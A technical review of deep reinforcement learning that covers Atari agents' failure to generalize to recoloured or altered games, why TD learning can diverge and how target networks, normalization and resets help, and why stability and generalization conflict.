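Changing a game's colours can wipe out nearly all of an agent's score or leave it unchanged. In River Raid, a game about flying a jet along a river, every agent tested on the new colours scored less than random play, which earns about 1,476 points. In Breakout, DQN and PPO lost nearly all their points when the paddle and ball changed colour, but none when the bricks turned red. The effect also depends on the agent, since the red bricks cut i-DQN's score from 259 to 103.

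Some recolourings alter many more pixels than others, which could explain some of these differences. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two Breakout tests that control for this by altering a similar number of pixels. One recolours the bricks, and the other recolours the score display and the wall above. A difference between their results would then depend mainly on which objects changed.

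### Following the opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, the agent and a computer-controlled opponent hit a ball back and forth. The opponent moves its paddle up or down toward the ball, so the paddle's height closely follows the ball's. An agent can therefore learn to return the ball by tracking the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

HackAtari breaks this link by freezing the opponent after each of its shots until the agent hits the ball back. The ball is still visible and moves as before, so an agent that tracks it should do at least as well as usual. Pong scores range from −21 to 21. With this change, DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15.

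The frozen paddle is unfamiliar to the agents, which could be enough to explain a drop in performance. But Delfosse and colleagues describe earlier work in which agents also failed to catch the ball when the opponent was hidden. Together, the two experiments make it more likely that the agents relied on the opponent's position. Saliency maps had not exposed this shortcut because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agents were using all three properly.

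Freezing the opponent changes the transitions, so it is not a superficial change either. But it reveals a shortcut that a change of appearance could also break. An agent that uses the opponent's paddle to locate the ball could fail if only the paddle's colour changed, even with the ball still visible.

IMPALA scored only 9 in ordinary Pong but still scored 6 when the opponent froze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its training method makes its policies more robust, although they did not test this separately. Its larger network is another possible reason. The paper's main text states that all the other pixel-based agents use the smaller NatureCNN, but its appendix describes the PPO agents as having an IMPALA-style network. If the appendix is right, this type of network was not enough to make PPO robust.

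In ordinary Pong, the opponent follows the ball so closely that training gives an agent little reason to rely on the ball rather than the opponent. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in language agents trained by reinforcement learning, which chose tools according to superficial cues in the prompt. The paper reports that this habit largely disappeared when the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80%.

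### The comparison with people

A drop in score is less surprising if the new game is harder, so Blüml and colleagues chose variations they expected people to find no harder than the originals, and recruited players online to check. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15 minutes. Of the 160 people who completed the study, the researchers excluded those who had clearly stopped playing or had technical problems, which left 128. The main text also gives 134, but the appendix confirms that the final dataset has 128.

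People's average scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and more sharply in Ms. Pac-Man (from 997 to 674), where the variation uses a new maze. Even there, every pixel-based agent lost a larger share of its score. The paper concludes that agents with superhuman scores may still lack a human-like understanding of the game.

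The comparison favours people in some ways. They could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. They also always played the original game first, so extra practice could have raised their score on the variation. In the paper's sample instruction page for Freeway, players could read that all the cars had stopped, although the researchers also asked participants to work out what had changed.

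The players were also beginners whose scores started much lower than the agents', so they had less room to fall. In Breakout, they averaged about 8 points on the original and 10 with the red paddle and ball. PPO fell from 391 to 4, below the players' average, but IMPALA still scored 76. In the altered Pong, people averaged −12, only slightly better than PPO and much worse than IMPALA. The study gives good evidence that people's skills carried over better than the agents' did, but not that people play the altered games better than every agent.

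### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

Blüml and colleagues also tested object-centric agents, which receive a description of the objects on the screen, such as their positions and sizes, instead of the raw image. One of these agents, trained with PPO on binary masks that mark where the objects are, scored almost the same after three colour changes that made ordinary PPO's scores collapse. Its score stayed at 96 in Boxing when the player turned red, went from 259 to 256 in Breakout with a red paddle and ball, and went from 7,958 to 7,850 in recoloured River Raid.

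Some object-based inputs gave less protection than others. An agent with a different kind of object mask scored 99 in the recoloured Breakout, down from 216 in the original, perhaps because its masks kept some of the objects' original appearance.

These agents still failed under most changes to gameplay. When all the cars in Freeway were stopped, the binary-mask agent's score fell from 33 to 0, even though the road was much safer to cross. In Frostbite, a game about jumping between moving ice floes, its score fell from 290 to 4 when the floes were lined up and stopped. SCoBots, whose policies are decision trees, were the most robust object-centric agents. Their performance fell by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games.

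The object-centric agents handle colour changes well because OCAtari, the software behind several of them, can read the objects' properties directly from the game's memory. The software has already found the objects before the policy chooses an action, so a new colour makes little difference. An agent that has to find objects in camera images would not have this advantage, and its object detector could fail when the objects' appearance changes. The results suggest that much of the trouble with colours comes from identifying objects in the image, while the failures in Freeway and Frostbite come from what the policy has learned to do with those objects.

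### Was the changed game harder for the agent?

A change that makes a game easier for people can make it harder for an agent. In Kangaroo, the player climbs through a level to rescue her baby and can also earn points by punching monkeys. Removing the monkeys and the falling coconuts makes the rescue safe, and people's average score rose from 460 to 2,431. The agents' scores fell to almost nothing, because they had learned to collect points mainly by fighting the monkeys. This drop reflects a difference between what the agents pursue and what people take the game to be about, and does not measure how well the agents cope with new images.

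A stronger check is to train a new agent on the altered game with the same kind of input. If the new agent does well, the images contain enough information to learn the game. Delfosse and colleagues did this with PPO in their original HackAtari study, using a shorter training run of 10 million frames.

| Game and change | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on change | Trained and tested on change | Random play on change |
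|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 0 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | −10.8 |
| Pong: opponent freezes | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −20.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: new maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 135 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 109 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every game in the table except Kangaroo, the fresh agent scored far higher than the transferred one, so neither greater difficulty nor missing information can explain most of the loss in those games. Freeway is the only one of them where the change was purely visual, and there the transferred agent still earned about three-quarters of the fresh agent's score. The much larger losses in Boxing and Pong came from gameplay changes.

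When even an agent trained from scratch on the modified game fails, as in Kangaroo, the result is harder to interpret. The game may be impossible with the given input, or the agent may never find the reward during training. Delfosse and colleagues favour the second explanation, since people can finish the level easily. Witty and colleagues found a similar case in Amidar. Agents trained on four of their five edits earned between 74% and 94% of the original agent's reward, but one trained with some of the enemies removed earned only 14%. A low score from a transferred agent on that edit is therefore little evidence of poor generalization.

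The worst recolourings in the 2025 study lack this check. The PPO agents received greyscale frames, so making the boxer red only changed its shade of grey. If that shade is close to the ring's, an agent may be unable to distinguish its own character from the background. All six pixel-based agents scored around zero or below on this version, which is consistent with the character being nearly invisible. The human results can't show whether it was, because the human players saw the game in colour.

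Breakout is a clearer case. IMPALA still scored 76 with the red paddle and ball, so at least the frames it received must have kept some useful information. Training a PPO agent on the recoloured version would show how much of the fall from 391 to 4 was avoidable.

Such checks are becoming much faster to run. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors. A PPO agent can now train from pixels on 100 million steps of a game in under an hour on a single processor, which makes it practical to train a new agent on each variation. The researchers also trained PPO agents on 15 of the unmodified games and tested them on various modified versions. Performance again tended to fall, and it rarely improved.

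*JAXtari* extends the HackAtari findings to new software and a wider set of changes, but the two research groups overlap, so it is not an independent replication. Its modifications change rules and rewards as well as colours, so the overall drop cannot be attributed to appearance alone.

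## Why can learning in the training environment diverge?

The Atari agents whose scores collapsed after a recolouring had all learned the original games first. Even that was an achievement, because the usual method of learning values has no general guarantee of converging.

With a fixed label $y$, as in supervised learning, the loss $\tfrac12 (y - V_w(s))^2$ is a fixed function of the network's weights $w$, so a small enough gradient step reduces it. TD learning replaces the label with $r + \gamma V_w(s')$:

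$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V_w(s') - V_w(s)\,]\,\nabla_w V_w(s)$$

This update takes the gradient of the prediction and treats the target as a constant, even though the target depends on the same weights. Researchers therefore call it a semi-gradient update.

In general, TD updates are not the gradient of any fixed loss. A table with two entries, $x$ for a first state and $y$ for a second, is an example. The first state leads to the second, the second ends the episode, and all rewards are zero. TD learning pushes $x$ in the direction $\gamma y - x$ and $y$ in the direction $-y$. If both were slopes of the same loss, the derivative of the first with respect to $y$ would equal the derivative of the second with respect to $x$, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. But these derivatives are $\gamma$ and 0, respectively.

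This table still converges because $y$ shrinks to zero and $x$ follows. Learning can therefore converge without a loss, but there is no guarantee that each small step reduces some fixed error.

### Two states and one weight

Now let the two states share a weight. State A has the value $w$ and state B has the value $2w$. The agent moves from A to B without a reward, and there are no rewards anywhere else, so the correct weight is 0. If the agent updates only on the move from A to B, each step gives

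$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(\gamma \cdot 2w - w) = [\,1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\,]\,w.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight grows by 8% a step and about 2,200-fold in 100 steps. Each update moves A's value toward its current target, but adding 1 to $w$ raises A's value by 1 and the target by 1.8, so the gap widens. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it for any $\gamma$ above 0.5. The function is not too simple for the task, because $w = 0$ gives the right value in both states.

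The weight converges again if the agent also learns from what happens after B. Suppose the episode ends there with no reward, so B's target is 0. An update at B then multiplies $w$ by $1 - 4\alpha = 0.6$, and one update at each state multiplies it by $1.08 \times 0.6 = 0.648$. An agent that passes through B every time it leaves A would update equally often at both states. For small steps, the weight shrinks on average as long as more than one update in six is at B.

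Two other changes also stop the growth, even if the agent never updates at B.

| Setup | Effect on the values |
|---|---|
| Original example | $w$ is multiplied by 1.08 at each update |
| Updates at A and B in turn | $w$ is multiplied by 0.648 per pair of updates |
| Updates at A towards the actual return, 0 | $w$ is multiplied by 0.9 at each update |
| Updates at A with a separate table entry for each state | A's value approaches 0.9 times B's value, which stays fixed |

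The last setup can settle on a wrong answer, because B's entry never changes from its starting value. But the error stays bounded.

### The deadly triad

The example diverges only when it combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, meaning data distributed differently from what the policy being evaluated would produce. Sutton and Barto call this combination the deadly triad in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (Weissmann, Aach and colleagues, 2026) attributes the instability of Q-learning with neural networks to this triad.

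The two-state example comes from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (1996). A year earlier, Baird published a larger counterexample in *Residual Algorithms*. All its rewards are zero and a linear function can represent the true values exactly, yet the weights grow without bound when the learner updates every state equally often. In 1997, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that TD learning with a linear function converges, under standard conditions, if the data come from the policy the learner is evaluating. They also constructed a nonlinear function with which TD learning diverges even on such on-policy data, so the proof doesn't extend to neural networks in general.

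Each part of the triad is hard to give up. An agent that learns from images needs function approximation, and bootstrapping lets it learn before an episode ends. Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the action with the highest estimated value, even when the agent explores by taking a different one.

Baird instead proposed taking the gradient of the whole squared TD error, including the target. In the two-state example, this multiplies $w$ by $1 - \alpha(2\gamma - 1)^2 = 0.936$ at each step, so $w$ converges. However, the method is often slower than TD learning, and when transitions are random, it needs two independent samples of the next state to avoid bias.

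### Inflated values in deep Q-networks

A deep Q-network (DQN) has all three parts of the triad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron et al., 2018) looked for divergence in such networks on Atari games. The agents received rewards between −1 and 1 and used $\gamma = 0.99$, so no true value could exceed $1/(1 - 0.99) = 100$. The paper calls estimates beyond 100 soft divergence.

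Unbounded growth was rare. Soft divergence was common with plain Q-learning, but the inflated values often returned to plausible levels later in training, probably because a DQN chooses actions using its own value estimates. If it overestimates a state's value, it tends to visit that state and collect the data that correct the error, whereas the learner in the two-state example never updates at B.

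Soft divergence still did harm, since agents with unrealistic values tended to play worse. It was less common when a separate network supplied the targets, and also with multi-step targets, which add up several real rewards before using a prediction. After $n$ steps the prediction is weighted by $\gamma^n$ instead of $\gamma$, so an error in it has less effect on the target.

### Replay, target networks and double Q-learning

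The first of the two stabilizers in standard DQN is experience replay. The agent stores its transitions in a buffer and trains on random samples from it. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so training on them in order would fit the network to the current situation and make it less accurate elsewhere. Random sampling avoids this by reducing the correlation between samples. In the two-state example, a buffer with equal numbers of both transitions would restore convergence. But the buffer also contains data from older policies, which makes training more off-policy, so replay can worsen that part of the triad.

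The second stabilizer is the target network, a copy of the Q-network with frozen weights $w^-$. The learning network moves towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{w^-}(s', a'),$$

and the agent overwrites the copy with the current weights every $m$ updates, for instance every 1,000. Between copies, the target stands still and the task is ordinary regression.

In the two-state example this only slows the divergence. After $m$ updates towards the frozen target, the weight is

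$$w = [\,1.8 - 0.8 \times 0.9^m\,]\,w^-.$$

With $m = 100$, the weight grows 1.8-fold in 100 updates instead of 2,200-fold. But it grows by the same factor after every copy, so it still diverges.

Double Q-learning reduces the overestimation caused by taking a maximum in the target. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent's estimate for each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 three times in four, so it averages 0.5 although the true maximum is 0. Bootstrapping then passes this overestimate back to earlier states. Double Q-learning chooses the action with one set of estimates and takes its value from another. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the chosen action's estimated value averages 0 in this example.

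The deep version of Double Q-learning chooses actions with the current network and evaluates them with the target network. The target network is an old copy of the current one, so their errors are not independent and some overestimation can remain. Double Q-learning also doesn't prevent divergence in the two-state example, which has no choice of action and therefore none of the overestimation that the method corrects.

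### When do target networks guarantee convergence?

Target networks were in standard use for years before there was a theory of when they help. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) gives conditions for the linear case, in which $Q$ is a weighted sum of fixed features. It compares ordinary linear Q-learning, which changes the target after every update, with projected Q-value iteration, which fits a frozen target exactly by least squares before refreshing it. A target network lies between these two extremes and approaches the second as $m$ grows.

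The main theorem for periodic copying shows that linear Q-learning converges for every sufficiently long period if the joint spectral radius of projected Q-value iteration is below 1. This radius is the fastest rate at which errors can grow when the greedy policy changes in the worst possible way between updates.

The theorem also assumes that no feature is a combination of the others, that the data cover every state and action, and that the step size $\alpha$ is below a limit that depends on the features and the data. Lee proves the theorem for average updates, which have no sampling noise, and expects the same test to work for noisy updates under standard conditions on the noise.

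A target network can also move gradually, by a fraction $\beta$ of the distance to the current weights at each step. Under the same conditions, this converges for every sufficiently small positive $\beta$.

Lee points out that either extreme can converge where the other fails. Variations on the two-state example show this by making B's value a different multiple of $w$, while the learner still updates only at A with $\gamma = 0.9$. The last two columns give the factor by which $w$ changes from one target refresh to the next, and $w$ diverges if the factor's absolute value exceeds 1.

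| Value of B | Step size | Refresh after every update | Refresh after three updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2w$ | 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.22 |
| $-\tfrac59 w$ | 1.5 | −1.25 | −0.69 |
| $-\tfrac53 w$ | 0.5 | −0.25 | −1.19 |

The longer period stabilizes the second case and destabilizes the third. Lee's theorems also require some updates at B, but if these were a very small share of all updates, the outcomes would not change. The theorems don't guarantee stability for intermediate periods, even when both extremes are stable. When the method does converge, its features limit the solution it can find, so the resulting policy may not be optimal.

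A long period also slows learning that is already stable. For a table that receives noise-free updates to every entry, Lee shows that each ordinary update multiplies the error by at most $1 - \alpha(1-\gamma)$, while each period of $m$ updates with a target network multiplies it by at most $\gamma + (1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)^m$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, 100 ordinary updates reduce the error bound by 63%, but 100 updates towards one frozen target reduce it by only 10%.

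Lee's follow-up, *Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning* (2026), takes a weighted average over all periods instead of choosing one, with the weights set by a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The resulting method is stable for small $\lambda$ if ordinary linear Q-learning is stable, and for $\lambda$ near 1 if projected Q-value iteration is stable. The analysis assumes that the equation both of these methods try to solve has exactly one solution, which is not always true with function approximation.

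Weissmann and colleagues study how the period between target copies should change during training. Early on, the values are so far from correct that even a rough fit to the target moves them in the right direction. Later, the error from a rough fit would outweigh the remaining improvement, so the learner needs more updates per target. For Q-learning with a table, they prove that the period should grow by a factor of about $\gamma^{-2/3}$ at each copy. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that is 7% per copy, or roughly tenfold over 33 copies. Learning with a fixed period takes more samples, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

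The experiments with fixed periods included a DQN on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. With short periods, the DQN sometimes failed completely. With medium periods, it learned quickly and then stalled, and with long periods it learned slowly but successfully. Lengthening the period during training made learning much steadier. However, the proof covers only tabular learning, where function approximation causes no trouble.

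### Normalization instead of a target network

For each input, layer normalization shifts and rescales a layer's activity so that its units have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, usually followed by a learned adjustment. This keeps the size of the layer's output bounded for any input.

A calculation with fixed features shows why size matters. Let $V(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is the vector of features for state $s$, and let $\delta$ be the TD error for a move from A to B. An update changes the weights by $\alpha\delta\,\phi(A)$, so the error for the same move becomes

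$$\delta_{\text{new}} = \delta\,[\,1 - \alpha(\|\phi(A)\|^2 - \gamma\,\phi(A)^\top\phi(B))\,].$$

The error grows if $\gamma\,\phi(A)^\top\phi(B)$ exceeds $\|\phi(A)\|^2$. In the two-state example, the features are 1 and 2, so the first quantity is 1.8 and the second is 1. If every feature vector has the same length, $\phi(A)^\top\phi(B)$ cannot exceed $\|\phi(A)\|^2$, so repeated updates on one transition cannot diverge when the step size is small. The network can still assign different values to A and B because their vectors can point in different directions. The product $\phi(A)^\top\phi(B)$ also measures the interference between the two states, and stability affects generalization through this interference.

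Feature vectors of equal length are not enough to prevent divergence when updates for several transitions interact and the network's features change during training. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) proves that even in this harder case, regularization such as layer normalization can make TD learning converge with off-policy data and no target network, under certain conditions. The paper applies these results in the parallelised Q-network (PQN), which has no target network or large replay buffer and instead learns from fresh data gathered by playing many copies of the environment at once.

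PQN was competitive on Atari games with Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN, and it trained up to 50 times faster than a traditional DQN. These results come partly from layer normalization and partly from training on fresh data from many parallel games. Such data are less correlated than consecutive frames from one game and closer to the current policy than data from an old buffer, so PQN also weakens the off-policy part of the triad.

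### When a network stops learning

Learning can stall even when value estimates remain bounded. An agent has to fit a long series of changing targets, and its network can gradually lose the ability to fit new ones. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) called this capacity loss in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*. Later work mostly calls it plasticity loss.

The danger is greatest when rewards are rare. Until the agent finds its first reward, the targets carry little information, and a network can fit them by giving nearly the same output for every image. Its internal features may then become too similar to distinguish states well once a reward does arrive. In the thesis, Lyle calls this catastrophic overfitting to early targets. When networks learned a sequence of prediction tasks on images of handwritten digits, low-capacity networks with ReLU units lost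 the most ability to fit later tasks. A ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative input, and one that outputs zero for every image receives no gradient with which to recover.

The remedy that Lyle, Rowland and Dabney proposed, InFeR (initial feature regularization), attaches several extra outputs $g_i$ to the network's last hidden layer. These outputs play no part in choosing actions. InFeR adds the penalty

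$$\sum_i \left(g_i(x; w) - \beta\, g_i(x; w_0)\right)^2$$

to the training loss, where $x$ is an observation, $w_0$ are the starting weights and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. To keep the penalty low, the network must preserve enough of its original variety to reproduce the outputs it had before training. With InFeR, agents earned some reward in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, although their only method of exploration was to take a random action now and then.

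*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) separates plasticity loss from diverging values. The paper measures plasticity by taking a trained network and training it further, for a fixed number of steps, on its own predictions plus random offsets. Plasticity is the fraction by which these steps reduce the loss, $(L_0 - L_T)/L_0$, where $L_0$ is the loss before them and $L_T$ the loss after. A network that reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0.1 scores 0.8.

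Researchers trained soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns a policy together with a Q-function, on three simulated walking and running tasks with random noise in the observations or actions. On the four-legged running task with the strongest observation noise, ordinary SAC's Q-values diverged and training never recovered. The same noise caused no comparable inflation on the humanoid walking task. Plasticity loss was worst early in training, and noise made it worse on these two tasks. Randomly altering training images to improve generalization can also destabilize value learning.

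Layer normalization mainly prevented the values from diverging, and the networks still lost some plasticity. Resetting all the networks every 200,000 steps protected against both problems, and its advantage grew with the observation noise. Combining resets with layer normalization did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise, but better under action noise. On the easiest task, noise increased plasticity, and more plastic networks performed slightly worse. The study used only five training runs per setting, but it gives reason to doubt that restoring plasticity always improves performance.

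### Resetting a network without erasing it

A full reset discards everything the network has learned. The agent can relearn much of it from the replay buffer, but its performance drops in the meantime. *FIRE* (Han, Park et al., 2026) looks for the smallest change to the weights that would make the network easy to train again.

For a weight matrix $W$, their measure of lost plasticity is $\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and the norm adds up the squares of all the entries. It is zero when the columns are perpendicular and have length 1. Han and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a low value limits the sharpness of the loss and the number of inactive units, and keeps the features varied. FIRE finds the matrix $\widetilde W$ that is closest to $W$ among those with a value of zero:

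$$\widetilde W = W(W^\top W)^{-1/2}$$

Any matrix can be written as a rotation or reflection, followed by a stretch along perpendicular directions and another rotation or reflection. FIRE keeps the rotations or reflections and sets every stretch factor to 1. If $W$ multiplies one direction by 5 and another by 0.1, nearly eliminating the signal along the second, the new matrix $\widetilde W$ multiplies both by 1.

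In practice, FIRE approximates this matrix by dividing $W$ by its overall size and then repeating the step $X \leftarrow 1.5X - 0.5\,XX^\top X$, which moves each stretch factor $\sigma$ to $1.5\sigma - 0.5\sigma^3$. A factor of 0.5 passes 0.99 after four steps, but a factor of 0.01 reaches only about 0.08 after five, so directions with factors near zero recover only partly. Five steps still gave good results in Han and colleagues' image-classification tests.

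For reinforcement learning, Han and colleagues applied FIRE once, halfway through training. They tested DQN on three Atari games known for severe plasticity loss and SAC on three humanoid control tasks, with many updates for each step of experience. Every method started from the same saved network and replay buffer, so chance differences before the reset could not affect the comparison. FIRE did better than a full reset on Asterix and about as well on BeamRider and DemonAttack. It also beat "shrink and perturb", which scales the weights down and adds noise, on all three games, but that method was competitive on the humanoid tasks.

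Han and colleagues chose these games because plasticity loss is severe there, so FIRE may help less elsewhere. The agents also kept their past data, and FIRE has not been tested in settings where agents cannot do so. The experiments tested learning in a single environment, without any change in appearance.

### How far have current methods cleared the hurdle?

Well-tuned agents now train reliably and reach high scores on many standard benchmarks. But Lyle notes that some of the most popular algorithms need careful tuning and engineering tricks to keep their weights from diverging, and Bordne and Biedenkapp's runs show that a widely used algorithm with default settings can still fail when the agent's sensors are noisy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists sensitivity to tuning and the lack of global convergence guarantees outside the tabular setting among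 the field's current weaknesses. Lee's results narrow this gap in guarantees only for linear functions that pass the stability test.

Policy-gradient methods avoid some of these problems. PPO trains its value function on data its current policy has just collected, so little of it is off-policy. Its updates also don't take a maximum over estimated values. Its main risk is a policy update that is too large. After a bad update, a supervised network still has the same training data, but a policy collects worse data, which may contain too few rewards for it to recover.

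PPO guards against this by clipping. If an action had a probability of 0.5 and turned out well, a typical setting removes the incentive to raise its probability beyond 0.6 before the agent collects new data. The probability can still pass 0.6, because updates for other observations change the same weights. A policy can also become nearly certain of its actions too early and stop exploring, so many agents receive a small bonus for keeping some randomness in their actions. A policy network also has to keep fitting new data as the agent improves, so it can lose plasticity even when its value estimates never diverge.

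## Why do stability and generalization pull against each other?

Interference can make TD learning diverge, but it is also the only way a network can learn anything about an image that never appears in training. Suppose the agent moves from state A to state B, and an update that raises A's value by 1 also raises B's by $k$. By the earlier calculation with fixed features, an update with step size $\alpha$ changes the TD error $\delta$ at A to

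$$\delta_{\text{new}} = \delta\,[\,1 - \alpha(1 - \gamma k)\,].$$

Now let C be a state that the agent never updates, and suppose C's image resembles A's as closely as B's does. An update that changes A's value by $\alpha\delta$ then changes C's by $k\alpha\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$:

| $k$ | TD error at A after one update | Share of A's update that reaches C |
|---|---|---|
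| 0 (lookup table) | $0.90\,\delta$ | 0% |
| 0.9 | $0.99\,\delta$ | 90% |
| 2 | $1.10\,\delta$ | 200% |

A lookup table removes the error quickly and can't diverge here, but C keeps its starting value forever. With $k = 0.9$, C learns almost everything that A learns, but A's error shrinks by only about 1% per update because its target keeps moving away. With $k = 2$ the error grows.

Consecutive frames of a game are usually very similar, and a smooth approximator gives similar observations similar values. Much of each update to one state's value therefore carries over to the next state, whose value is used to compute the target. In earlier experiments on classic control tasks, which Lyle and colleagues review, approximators with less of this interference learned faster and more stably.

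*Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "interference" only for updates that damage what the agent has already learned. That usage would hide the conflict between stability and generalization, because the same effect that worsens one prediction may improve another.

### Unseen states can feed back into training

Lyle and colleagues extend this reasoning to any number of states with a kernel, a function $K(x, y)$ that gives how strongly an update at state $y$ moves the prediction at state $x$. Neural networks follow such a rule with a fixed kernel in the limit of infinite width. Suppose the agent updates only a set of training states, and let $\delta_t(y)$ be the average TD error at $y$. The value of every state $x$, trained or not, then changes at the rate

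$$\frac{dV_t(x)}{dt} = \sum_{y\,\in\,\text{train}} K(x, y)\,\delta_t(y).$$

A supervised network with fixed labels follows the same formula, with its prediction errors in place of $\delta_t$. Its predictions on unseen images depend on training but don't affect it. Under TD learning, $\delta_t(y)$ includes the discounted value of the next state, which the agent may never train on. Any error in that value enters the training target, and as the network fits the target, the kernel spreads the change back to the unseen state. A larger kernel between trained and unseen states lets the agent generalize more, but it can also strengthen this feedback loop.

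An agent can bootstrap from states it never updates if its replay buffer has dropped some transitions, or if the target is based on an action that the agent did not take.

Lyle and colleagues illustrate the loop with 50 states in a circle. The policy always moves to the next state, one state gives a reward, and the agent trains on 40 states but never on the other ten. The kernel falls off with distance at a rate set by the lengthscale. With a short lengthscale, the agent fitted the training states easily and predicted zero everywhere else. With long lengthscales and $\gamma = 0.99$, the TD estimates diverged.

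Monte Carlo learning, which fits the actual returns instead of bootstrapped targets, did not diverge with the same kernels. A milder trade-off remained, because a long lengthscale improved predictions on the ten unseen states but blurred the jump in value at the reward.

### TD learning fits differences before levels

A kernel describes where an update spreads. Lyle and colleagues also ask which errors TD learning removes first. To find out, they return to a lookup table, hold the policy fixed, and update all states continuously at the same rate.

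Let $P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and $R$ the vector of expected rewards. TD learning moves the vector of estimates as

$$\frac{dV_t}{dt} = R + \gamma P V_t - V_t.$$

The true values satisfy $V^\pi = R + \gamma P V^\pi$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the motion of the error $e_t = V_t - V^\pi$:

$$\frac{de_t}{dt} = -(I - \gamma P)\,e_t.$$

An eigenvector $v$ of $P$ is a pattern of values over the states that keeps its shape when each state's value is replaced by the average value of its next state. The pattern only changes size, by a factor $\lambda$, so $Pv = \lambda v$. An error with this pattern decays as

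$$e_t = e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda)}\,e_0.$$

A constant pattern has $\lambda = 1$, and one that flips sign at every step has $\lambda = -1$. Lyle and colleagues call a pattern smooth if its values change little, on average, from one state to the next. An eigenvector is smooth when its $\lambda$ is close to 1, so smooth errors decay slowest. Under Monte Carlo learning, errors of every pattern decay as $e^{-t}$.

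Suppose two states, A and B, alternate forever, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Any pair of errors can be split into a shared part, which is the same in both states and has $\lambda = 1$, and a difference, which has opposite signs and has $\lambda = -1$. The shared part decays at a rate of $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$ and the difference at $1 + 0.99 = 1.99$. At $t = 1$, which is roughly ten updates of each state with a step size of 0.1, about 99% of the shared part remains but only 14% of the difference. Monte Carlo learning leaves 37% of both.

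Suppose the true values are 10 and 8 and all estimates start at 0.

| | A | B | Average | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 10 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| TD learning at $t = 1$ | 0.95 | −0.77 | 0.09 | 1.73 |
| Monte Carlo at $t = 1$ | 6.32 | 5.06 | 5.69 | 1.26 |

TD learning has found nearly the right gap between A and B but almost none of their shared level. B's estimate has even moved in the wrong direction. The rewards that produce these true values are 2.08 in A and −1.9 in B, and while all estimates are 0, the targets equal these rewards. TD learning therefore lowers B's estimate at first, although it is already 8 too low. The shared error only falls to 14% by $t = 199$.

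The TD loss gives the same ranking. Lyle and colleagues show that an error along an eigenvector contributes to the squared TD error in proportion to $(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2$. In the example, this factor is 0.0001 for the shared part and about 3.96 for the difference, so correcting the shared part does little to reduce the TD error. They found the same order of learning in a discretized Mountain Car, where errors along the patterns with negative eigenvalues disappeared sooner than errors along the 25 smoothest patterns.

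### From learning order to memorization

Neural networks in supervised learning tend to fit smooth, simple structure first and irregular detail later. TD learning supplies its targets in the opposite order. Most value functions consist mainly of smooth patterns, which a network could extend to new observations, but these patterns appear in the targets only after many rounds of bootstrapping. Until then, the network has to fit abrupt differences between neighbouring states, and its predictions for one state are of little use for estimating the value of the next.

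Two small experiments by Lyle and colleagues support parts of this argument. They fitted values for random walks on randomly generated graphs, training on a subset of the states and using a kernel built from the 20 smoothest patterns. Adding training states improved predictions on the remaining states when the targets were the true values, but not when the targets contained only the 20 least smooth patterns. The kernel could not have represented those patterns anyway, so the result mainly shows that such targets give a smooth approximator little information about states outside the training set. Adding training states also didn't help when the targets summed rewards over only a few steps, but it did when the sums were longer.

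The other experiment tested whether early targets have lasting effects. Networks first learned rapidly oscillating functions and then trained on a value function. They fitted the value function at the training states but interpolated badly between those states. This supports the idea that irregular early targets damage a network. Because both stages used fixed targets, it doesn't show that TD targets in a real game are irregular enough to do so.

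So far the theory treats learning as continuous and, in the kernel result, $K$ as fixed. Real networks take finite steps and their features change. A second-order analysis adds the main effect of the step size. While the target is frozen, gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ behaves approximately like continuous descent on

$$L(w) + \frac{\alpha}{4}\,\|\nabla L(w)\|^2,$$

where $L$ is the TD loss. The extra term favours flat regions, in which a noisy step does little damage. TD learning adds a further term because each update also moves the target, and in Lyle's thesis this term partly offsets the penalty along smooth patterns.

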